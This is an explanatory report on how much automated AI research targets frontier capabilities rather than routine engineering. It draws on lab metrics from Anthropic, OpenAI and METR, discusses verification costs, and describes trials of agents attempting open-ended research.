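# Whether automated AI research would concentrate on frontier capabilities or remain on routine work

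## What counts as frontier work, and which share is in question?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the research and engineering that produce more capable or cheaper AI systems. Until a few years ago, people did almost all of it. AI systems now write code, run experiments and monitor training runs for the models that will replace them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that AI systems write more than 80% of its new code. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have predicted an automated researcher within years. An automated researcher is an AI system that carries out research tasks with little or no human help.

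Automated AI research can include both frontier and routine work. Frontier work seeks a method or capability beyond those already established. Routine work applies, tunes, debugs or maintains known methods, even when the model being improved is the most advanced in the world. The share of automated effort that goes to frontier work, and whether that share grows as the systems improve, matters for forecasts of AI progress. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) points to forecasts in which the ability to propose new ideas, beyond optimising in small steps, is key to self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up through its own feedback without more people or computing power.

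### One project, from question to deployment

*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, lists the tasks that make up AI R&D. It is named after O*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks. The list covers over sixty tasks in six categories, which Envisioning's *O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each task is rated from 0 to 5 by how much of it AI does. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person leads. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at 5 it works alone or nearly so. The rating does not measure how new a task is, and every category includes both new and familiar work.

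Suppose a team wants to reduce the compute its language model uses to read very long documents. Most of that compute goes to attention, the operation that relates each word to the words before it. The team first has to decide what question to ask. Adopting a more efficient variant of attention from a published paper is a routine choice. Suspecting that all the published variants fail for the same reason, and asking what would avoid it, is frontier work. It requires research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

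Experiment design also includes both routine and frontier work. Comparing the old model with the new one at three sizes on standard tests follows a template, but if the new model forgets things in a way no existing test catches, someone has to invent one that does. Building the model is mostly routine programming and debugging, but it stops being routine if the new operation has no fast implementation on existing chips.

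The trial runs come next, followed by the full training run if they go well. *Infrastructure and platforms for training* describes how the team behind OPT-175B, a large language model that Meta released in 2022, spent large parts of the day watching curves, pausing unstable runs, restarting from saved copies and swapping out faulty machines. This work is routine, but it becomes research when an instability appears only at a scale nobody has tried before and no known remedy fixes it. Epoch AI also puts deployment under Run. Most deployment work is keeping a service up, but it occasionally involves searching for a new way to serve the model cheaply.

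Analysis involves plotting results, repeating runs, and occasionally noticing that a small anomaly undermines the whole explanation. Communication comes closest to being entirely routine. Writing a memo of key takeaways nearly always is, but a team sometimes has to work out what a strange result is before it can write it up.

A project with a frontier aim therefore consists largely of routine hours. The researchers interviewed in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) said that creating hypotheses was fast and implementing them was time-consuming, but that both were crucial. Frontier and routine work can only be usefully distinguished at the level of tasks, because counting whole projects would class all of the attention project as frontier work, when frontier tasks may make up a tenth of it.

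AI's independence varies by stage of research, but a single stage can include both frontier and routine work. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and web search, rates AI's independence in the project's own workflow on a five-level scale. Operational tasks such as experimentation and deployment reached level 4. Designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm was at level 2, where AI executes procedures that people specify. These ratings are the team's own judgement of autonomy, and they do not separate new designs from routine design work, such as choosing a standard architecture.

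### The kind of work and the size of its effect

Routine tuning is hard to classify when it makes a leading model better than any model before it, because the work is routine but the result is at the frontier. Anthropic argues that most progress happens this way. It says ideas like the Transformer, the architecture under today's language models, arrive years apart, and in between "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again". This is one laboratory's description of its field, and it doesn't break down gains by type of work, but it shows why the kind of work and the size of its effect need to be measured separately.

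Jaffe and Sherburn measured both by giving 20 AI models eight open-ended AI R&D problems. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming each time. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. To reach comparable scores, the best human expert on each problem used on average 2.3 times as much chip time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

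They then used an AI model with web search to label 540 of the AI-made submissions by how new the method was:

- *Tuned*: an existing recipe, perhaps with adjusted settings.
- *Composed*: a new combination of published parts, each used essentially as published.
- *Modified*: at least one borrowed part has a changed structure.
- *Invented*: at least one structural part does not exist in the literature.

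None of the 540 was classified as Invented. The more efficient runs contained more Composed and Modified work, but a model could beat the experts without inventing anything.

The human experts had no Invented submissions either. Of their submissions, 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. Forty hours on one chip, with scores usually back within ten minutes, probably gave little reason to try something radical, so the lack of Invented submissions reflects the problems as much as the models. Anyone measuring frontier work also has to decide which categories count. The experts' share of frontier work is zero if only Invented counts, and 8% if Modified counts too.

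Labelling only finished products also misses unsuccessful frontier work. Frontier work seeks a new method, so it includes a month of failed attempts to find one but not a lucky adjustment to an old recipe. Jaffe and Sherburn partly addressed this by labelling about 1,600 more experiments, including failed and rejected ones, from the best tenth of runs, and found none that were Invented.

### Three quantities that sound alike

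The *frontier share* is the fraction of automated research effort that goes to frontier work. The *AI share of frontier work* is the fraction of all frontier work, human and automated, that AI does. Unlike these two measures of effort, the fraction of total progress due to AI measures results.

Suppose AI systems at a laboratory work 100 hours in one month and 1,000 hours in a month a year later. They spend a tenth of their time on frontier work in both months. The human researchers spend 90 hours on frontier work in each of those months.

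| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| All AI hours | 100 | 1,000 |
| AI hours on frontier work | 10 | 100 |
| Human hours on frontier work | 90 | 90 |
| Frontier share | 10% | 10% |
| AI share of frontier work | 10% | 53% |

The share of AI hours spent on frontier work has not changed, yet AI has gone from doing a tenth of the frontier work to more than half (100 hours out of 190). In general, if *f* is the share of AI hours spent on frontier work, *N* the number of AI hours and *h* the number of human frontier hours, AI's share of frontier work is *fN*/(*fN* + *h*). With *f* still at 10%, 10,000 AI hours would bring it to 92%. AI can therefore spend most of its hours on routine work and still do most of a laboratory's frontier work. If the researchers had raised their own frontier hours from 90 to 900, however, AI's 100 frontier hours would have been only 10% of the total.

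None of this determines how much of the progress AI is responsible for. If an AI hour on frontier work yields a fifth as much progress as a human hour on frontier work, and routine hours yield none, AI accounts for 18% of the later month's progress. If each of the 900 routine AI hours instead yields a twentieth as much as a human frontier hour, AI accounts for 42%, even though the table is unchanged.

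Even that sum is valid only if contributions add up, and they rarely do, because an idea contributes little until somebody runs the experiment. A better question is how much slower progress would be without AI, and estimates differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. Anthropic's estimate, as Redwood Research reads it, implies that staff would have to work closer to forty times as fast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that growing automation may be needed just to keep progress at its present pace.

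Published figures seldom match any of the three quantities. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D, but that figure includes both frontier and routine work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask laboratories to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces. That would come closer to the share of progress due to AI, but the frontier share would still be unknown.

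### A frontier that stays put, or one that moves

Whether work counts as frontier work depends on the date, because the definition relies on what is "already established" at a given time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions two easy gains that AI research has used up: removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and amount of data. Both were research findings in 2022, but an agent that does either today is following standard practice.

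A fixed definition of frontier work covers whatever would have counted as frontier on a chosen date, such as October 2026. A moving definition covers whatever goes beyond the methods established at the time of the work. Suppose AI systems work for 1,000 hours in 2028 and spend 400 of them on problems that nobody could solve in October 2026. If 300 of those 400 hours are spent applying solutions that have since become standard, the frontier share is 40% on the fixed definition and 10% on the moving one.

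A fixed definition of frontier work can track growing AI ability only up to a point. Benchmarks, for example, are fixed lists of problems, so they can show little further progress once AI solves nearly all of them. Anthropic describes scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published research, rising from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. The list of tasks can also become outdated, since more automation could shift people towards verifying experiments, as Chan and colleagues expect.

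A moving definition avoids that problem but creates another. If "hardest now" comes to mean "what AI cannot yet do", the frontier share is zero by definition and no discovery could raise it. Frontier work therefore has to be measured against what the whole field knows, including both people and machines. The moving definition then suits the question of whether AI is finding new methods, while the fixed definition suits the question of whether AI can now do what used to need a leading researcher.

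### Length of tasks and kinds of computing power

The usual measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, usually reports it at a 50% success rate. Tadepalli estimates that the time horizon doubles every four to seven months. Anthropic reports that it rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later.

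However, a long task can be routine, such as watching a training run for three weeks, and the idea behind a new method may take only an afternoon. Epoch AI also objects that the benchmarks used to measure the time horizon leave out much of real research, such as coordinating five projects without a clear criterion for success. A longer horizon is therefore evidence that AI can take on bigger pieces of work, but only indirect evidence about the frontier share.

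Computing power, or compute, has several uses in AI R&D that are easy to confuse. *Training compute* produces the model. *Experiment compute* goes into the trial runs and tests along the way. *Inference compute* runs existing models, including automated researchers. In Jaffe and Sherburn's work, the 40 chip hours were experiment compute. The text that the AI researcher generated while thinking used inference compute, which did not count against that budget.

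Thinking more between experiments can sometimes save experiment compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, it used experiment compute 1.38 times as efficiently, but the total cost was 53% higher. The 95% interval for the efficiency ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain in efficiency.

Frontier work's share depends on whether one counts AI hours or experiment compute. If the 100 frontier hours in the example above include a few large trial runs, frontier work could take 10% of the AI hours but half of the experiment compute.

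### What people expect

Some expect AI to take on increasingly ambitious research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI would carry out months-long AI R&D projects by mid-2028. Anthropic suggests that AI may eventually acquire research taste, as it did the ability to explain jokes.

Others expect AI to stay with the easier gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from the observation, credited to several well-known researchers, that AI contributes to leading research but picks "only low-hanging fruit". A forum post on the same model, *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, estimates very loosely that agents in March 2026 could advance an optimisation problem by about a month of professional effort before stalling until stronger models or better supporting software arrived. The researchers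 Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* also thought engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

The two camps disagree less than it seems because they are partly discussing different things. The forecast of months-long projects concerns *reach*, the hardest research task or discovery that an AI system can manage on its own. Reach could grow with every new model while the frontier share stayed at 10%, if the definition of frontier work moved too.

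## What does AI do inside the laboratories today?

Outsiders know about automated AI research mainly from what the developers choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, calls these releases "patchy, voluntary". Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of the work AI leads, how long their agents run and how often those agents succeed. (Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor.) None of these figures measures the frontier share, though OpenAI's breakdown of what its agents write comes fairly close.

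### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index that applies Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale to its own research and engineering. Mint reports that Claude worked at level 4, "leads", in 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At that level a person only makes the request and supervises. At level 3, "collaborates", Claude does large parts of the task under close human direction. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so between 64% and 74% was at level 3.

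At level 5, AI would find the problem, decide what work it needed, and develop, test and deploy a solution. At every level Claude has reached, a person still supplies the question, but level 4 can include frontier work. For example, a researcher could ask Claude why all the published variants of efficient attention fail in the same way, then leave it to investigate for a day. The index would rate this task the same as tidying up a data pipeline.

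The 26% is also a fraction of all AI R&D at Anthropic, by people and machines together, whereas the frontier share is a fraction of the automated work alone. Suppose a laboratory has 100 equal tasks and AI leads 26 of them, so the index is 26%. The frontier share is zero if all 26 are debugging and monitoring, but 19% if five of them are searches for a new method.

Part of the steep rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may come from counting tasks above a threshold, and the work itself may have changed more gradually. Such a count stays near zero while people slowly give the AI less direction, then climbs quickly when many tasks cross the threshold at about the same time.

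Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using Slack messages and other internal documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. Work records also probably show who ran an experiment more reliably than who thought of it. An idea from a lunch conversation may never appear in Slack, and much of the difference between frontier and routine work lies in the ideas.

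### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and announced on 6 September that it had met that goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that works under a person's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI's next goal is to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

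A well-defined task can still be frontier work, such as testing a proposed training method that nobody has tried. But under the intern's job description, people define the tasks, so reaching the goal is evidence only of what AI can do once a person has specified the task.

OpenAI also found that in mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time. The median researcher, ranked by agent usage, was using more than $600 of inference compute a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

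eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents and not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that runs for eight hours might do what a person does in one hour, or in forty.

The AI share of frontier work grows with the number of agent hours. If people spent 30% of their hours on frontier work and agents ran 3.1 times as many hours, agents would contribute 17% of all frontier hours by spending 2% of their time on it, and 51% by spending 10%. Anthropic also runs agents on a large scale, with about 30,000 working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform.

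### What the agents' output goes to

The best evidence on how much of AI's work goes to frontier capabilities comes from OpenAI's analysis of what its coding agents write. The company sorted the agents' output tokens (the word fragments a language model produces) into Epoch AI's six categories of AI R&D. In January 2026, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total.

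Other evidence from OpenAI suggests that agents do help researchers with technical problems. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could bring broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI doesn't think the questions moved to another channel run by people. Agents seem to have taken over a good deal of this routine work.

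A search for a new method could produce tokens in all six categories, so "minimal planning" does not imply minimal frontier work.

Token counts also depend on length. A decision to abandon a line of research fits in one sentence, while the code behind it may run to thousands of lines. A record of everything a leading human researcher typed in a year would probably contain little high-level planning too, and without such a record to compare against, it is hard to tell how much the agents' output differs from a person's. The breakdown still makes it unlikely that agents were choosing much of OpenAI's research agenda in August, which agrees with the company's own account.

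OpenAI found that in August the number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The increase coincided with greater use of agents, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly. The additional experiments could be attempts at new methods or a finer search through the settings of old ones.

### Success on real research tasks

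OpenAI measured how often agents succeeded at tasks its researchers actually gave them, rather than on benchmarks, which give every model the same problems. An AI classifier judged whether each attempt succeeded, and the company grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them. Success rates generally rose in several of these groups between January and July 2026.

Over the last six months, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that AI completed successfully and that would take a human four to eight hours. Successes with intervention are weaker evidence that AI can work independently than successes on a benchmark where nobody may step in. If a researcher notices after two hours that the agent is testing the wrong thing and redirects it, the result may depend more on two minutes of human judgement than on the remaining hours of automated work.

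The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). On his reading, OpenAI's agents had an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes on real research tasks in both January and July. If the horizon had doubled every four to seven months, as Tadepalli estimates for the usual measure, it would have reached between 27 and 42 minutes by July.

Naam's reading is compatible with OpenAI's statement that success rates rose, because an 80% horizon depends only on where the success rate crosses 80%. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks in both months, while their success on four-hour tasks rises from 40% to 55%. Their 80% horizon is still 15 minutes, even though they have improved at long tasks.

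The tasks may also have become harder. OpenAI reports that researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer work. If they also delegate more difficult tasks of the same length, a flat success rate could hide an improvement in the agents. The company also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which biases the result in the other direction. It is easy to tell whether a fix to a broken script works, but it can take weeks to learn whether a new training method does. The excluded tasks therefore probably include a disproportionate amount of frontier work, and success on the remaining tasks may be a poor measure of how well agents do that work.

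Naam's flat line is a reason not to assume that benchmark gains carry over to daily research. It concerns reliability on tasks that people chose to delegate. The share of time agents spend on frontier work could grow even if their horizon stayed flat, or shrink even if it rose.

### Why the share of code says little

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* report different figures from the same announcement. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet, Google's parent company, as saying that AI generates half of Google's new code.

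Even an exact figure for AI's share of the code would reveal little about the frontier share, because it measures only who wrote the code, and ideas can take very different amounts of code to implement. If a researcher invents a new attention operation and asks Claude to program it, Claude may write all 2,000 lines. A new training objective might take only one line, which barely changes the figure if the researcher types it personally. Having Claude rename a variable across hundreds of files could add more to AI's share than either invention.

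Counting merged code also misses much of the unsuccessful frontier work, because a laboratory has little reason to merge code from a failed attempt, though it does merge successful repairs to the data pipeline.

Anthropic divides the work of building a leading model into two broad categories, and it counts writing code and setting up infrastructure as engineering. AI could write all the code without choosing any of the research questions. Faster coding also doesn't speed up everything else. The Next Web reports that human review of code became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more of it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time.

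### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All the figures so far come from the companies themselves. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR, the non-profit that produces the time-horizon measurements, worked inside Anthropic with access to private data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, which held around fifteen interviews and took no payment from Anthropic.

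METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

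The estimate depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, as Bot Mutiny reports, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. One possible explanation is that earlier scores understated what Anthropic's models could do. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index could also exaggerate real improvement because it consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check.

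METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with considerable uncertainty, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress would be roughly 40% slower without AI. With the same 80% share, the figure would be 18% if the pace had risen to 1.3 times its earlier level, and 53% if it had tripled. AI's full contribution is probably somewhat larger, because researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period.

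Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls. Those using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and making one person faster doesn't make the company faster by the same factor. Someone who writes an experiment in ten minutes instead of two hours may still wait three days for it to run.

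METR (2026) had already criticised this sort of evidence in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It found that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is difficult to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

METR's account of how people use AI tells us more about the division between frontier and routine work than the speed-up does. Infobae reports that R&D at Anthropic advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who summarised METR's conclusion as being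 that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This conclusion does not establish how much frontier work agents do, since they could spend many hours on it either helping people or failing by themselves.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish said that the exact causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that revealing them could show other developers how to reproduce it. Without knowing those causes, readers cannot tell whether AI mostly tunes existing methods faster or helps to find new ones.

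Redaction has already affected how the public understands Anthropic's progress. The public version of its August risk report said AI was speeding up research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two seemed plausible, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

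### What the laboratories do not publish

Two groups of researchers have listed data that would help. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for automation, its effect on progress and how well people oversee it. Cunningham and colleagues have a shorter wish list for their economic models. It consists of the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how quickly the training compute needed for a given ability falls), the division of R&D spending among inputs, and direct measures of what AI contributes to research. Several items on the two lists bear on frontier work:

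| Missing figure | Proposed by | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of compute among uses | Chan and colleagues | The frontier share, if it separates agents' inference compute by kind of work |
| R&D spending on people, data, experiment compute and inference compute | Cunningham and colleagues | The size of the automated effort compared with the human one |
| Share of technical advances that AI produces | Cunningham and colleagues | AI's share of results |
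| How researchers spend their time | Chan and colleagues | Human hours on frontier work |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Chan and colleagues | How far AI influences the research agenda |

The most useful figure would be a breakdown of agents' inference compute by the novelty of the work. If a laboratory spends $100 million running automated researchers, and $8 million of that goes to searches for new methods, its frontier share, measured in compute, is 8%. If we knew only that the laboratory spent $100 million on agents and $400 million on trial runs, the share could be anywhere from zero to 100%. OpenAI's token breakdown is a start, but it sorts the work by stage of research, not novelty.

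The share of technical advances made by AI would measure discovery better if laboratories agreed on how to assign credit. Suppose a new model uses 20 advances, of which AI made five alone, people made five alone, and people and AI made ten together. AI's share is 25% if only its independent advances count, 50% if joint advances count half, and 75% if they count in full. Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, so joint advances are probably common and the choice of rule would make a large difference. Laboratories would also need to separate new methods from successful tuning.

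Anthropic can sort its compute by purpose. During one week in July 2026, safety work received about 6% of its compute for AI R&D and about 12% of its compute for AI-driven AI R&D, according to Mint. Since safety's share differed between automated research and AI R&D as a whole, the mix of frontier and routine work may differ too.

Work is harder to sort by novelty than by purpose, because novelty depends on what the field already knows. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model with web search to label submissions. A laboratory could do the same with a sample of its agent records and have researchers check the labels. It would need to define frontier work in advance, include abandoned work, and repeat the exercise at intervals.

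A single week's figures might still mislead, since compute can move quickly between uses. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, a model it suspected of having critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI found that in the following week, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by a further 59.2% in the training workloads it analysed. Researchers moved much of it to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. It is unclear from these figures whether the replacement projects were frontier work, but a security rule changed the mix of research within days, without any change in what the agents could do.

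Chan and colleagues think companies could track some of the missing data relatively easily, namely researcher headcount, the distribution of compute and the capital share (the part of R&D spending that goes to capital such as computing equipment). Measuring how researchers spend their time would take more effort. For commercially sensitive figures, they suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals before publication. In November, McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed of progress.

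## Why is frontier research harder to hand over?

In the laboratories' figures, agents write code, run experiments and monitor training while people choose the questions. Researchers had expected something similar. In interviews that Epoch AI published in August 2024, all eight researchers thought that engineering work such as coding and debugging would drive the automation of AI R&D over the next five years, but they disagreed about the pace. Two expected agents to turn plain-language descriptions into working experiments within that time. Two others expected only a modest effect, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

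Epoch AI also showed them sample tasks, such as replacing a model's attention operation with a less compute-intensive variant, then retraining and testing the model. Six of the eight doubted that AI would soon manage such tasks on its own. Two years later, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) described agents that repaired GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The eight researchers were right about what AI would automate first, but most of them underestimated how soon it would happen.

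They also named obstacles, including novelty and open-ended planning. One gave the example of telling an agent to raise a model's test score from 75% to 80% and leaving it to work out how. Agents have since become good at this sort of task when the score is quick to compute. The best model that Jaffe and Sherburn tested beat human experts on open-ended problems of this type. The difficulty now seems to depend less on how open-ended a task is than on how hard it is to judge the answer.

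### Tuning a kernel and changing an architecture

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics chip. Within minutes, an agent that has rewritten a kernel can run the old and new versions on the same inputs, check that the outputs match, and time both. Changes to a prompt, the written instructions a model receives, are almost as easy to check if there is a set of questions with known answers.

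A change to the architecture used in pre-training, the stage in which a language model first learns from a huge body of text, takes far more work to check. The agent has to train the old and new models, tune each so the comparison is fair, and repeat the runs to see whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Even then, a lower average error may hide the loss of an ability that nobody tested. The *verification cost* of a proposed improvement is the time, compute and judgement needed to tell whether it works.

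Mistakes are also harder to recognise. A researcher interviewed by Epoch AI asked what to conclude when an agent tries a new architecture and reports failure, since the idea may be bad or the agent may have implemented it badly. A faulty kernel usually gives wrong outputs, but a faulty implementation of a good architecture can produce a model that works slightly worse than the old one, just as a bad idea would.

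Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much models rely on a ready-made measure of progress. For four of their eight problems, they withheld the scoring function and the data for checking solutions, and told the models only that a hidden score existed. On these problems, Claude Opus 5.0 used experiment compute 1.12 times as efficiently as the best human experts with the score available, and 0.54 times as efficiently without it. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts also had the score, so the lower figures understate how the models compare with people. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden data, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and the resulting tests often predicted the real score poorly.

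Feedback on an architecture can also be slow, because small trials may mislead. One researcher told Epoch AI that frontier tasks include finding training methods that have never worked on small models but work on large ones. If a new architecture does worse than the old one at 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but better at 10 billion, an agent that keeps only changes that improve the latest score would discard it after the small run. To find the benefit, someone needs a good argument for why the results should improve with scale, and has to keep paying for larger runs while they are still bad.

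The more compute each experiment needs, the fewer ideas an agent can try. With 1,000 hours on one chip, it could run 60,000 one-minute kernel tests, but only three comparisons of two architectures if a fair comparison takes 300 chip hours. An agent can make up for poor judgement about kernels by trying thousands of them. With only three attempts at an architecture it has to choose well, so research taste matters much more there.

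Human researchers also have to train the large model and wait for the result. But slow and expensive experiments remove much of the agents' advantage, which comes from working quickly and trying many things. Performance then depends mostly on judgement, where people are still strong.

Good predictions could replace some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each one and the earlier results in the same run. Models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess that the score will not change and the limit set by random variation. If the trend continues, they would close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

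Models are also weaker than experts at judging which results matter. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a run). It also bundled several training runs into one experiment and rarely abandoned an idea partway through. Skipping repeats does little harm with a kernel, which the agent can time again in a minute, but mistaking a chance improvement in an architecture for a real one could waste weeks.

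### Few examples to learn from

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works well for writing kernels, because a program can score any number of attempts, but poorly for designing new architectures, because successes are rare and each trial is expensive. Models can also learn from published papers, but papers mostly record what worked and leave out much of the reasoning behind abandoned attempts.

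An AI judge could supply the missing scores by assessing research without repeating it. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if a judge could reliably recognise good research, reinforcement learning might bring quick progress. The AI reviewer in their tests never accepted a draft, but both final papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a study by Baig, Joren and Benton in which automated judges matched experts' preferences little better than chance.

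Another option is to run the ideas and reward the model based on the results rather than on an opinion of the proposal. Kanke describes *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) as work on learning from large batches of executed ideas. However, every reward requires an experiment, so the method should work best for research that already takes few resources to verify.

### Two research questions and six days

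Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended research by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Personas* was about the characters that language models adopt and how to control them. *TabPFN* was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables has shifted away from what the model was meant to handle. The agents could not find the answers online. The original authors, who had worked on the questions for months, graded the results.

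Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension, along with $3,000 for model use, separate credit for GPUs and full web access. It reviewed the literature, ran the experiments and wrote a paper. People intervened only to fix the supporting software, supply access, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The authors gave the papers 2 ("reject") and 1 ("strong reject") out of 6.

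The agents started with reasonable ideas, which both authors found similar to their own early approaches. The problems began after the first disappointing experiments. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent used small tests to rule out six approaches within fourteen hours, then argued that no detector of the required kind could exist. It had 110 hours left before the original deadline but did not change its approach again.

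The AI reviewer raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A person with that much time and money left might have started again. But the task required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results.

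The team repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and got a similar result. This agent found and used a real dataset in which the data shifts, whereas the earlier agents had relied mostly on artificial shifts. But it spent most of its $3,000 budget trying out hypotheses and ran out of money in just over two days, before it could test its best candidate properly.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The team also discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Their expectations don't fully explain the results, though. Before the test, the median guess among twelve coauthors was a 30% chance of a weak accept or better, and nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The agents did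 better at engineering than the coauthors expected, but they failed at the research.

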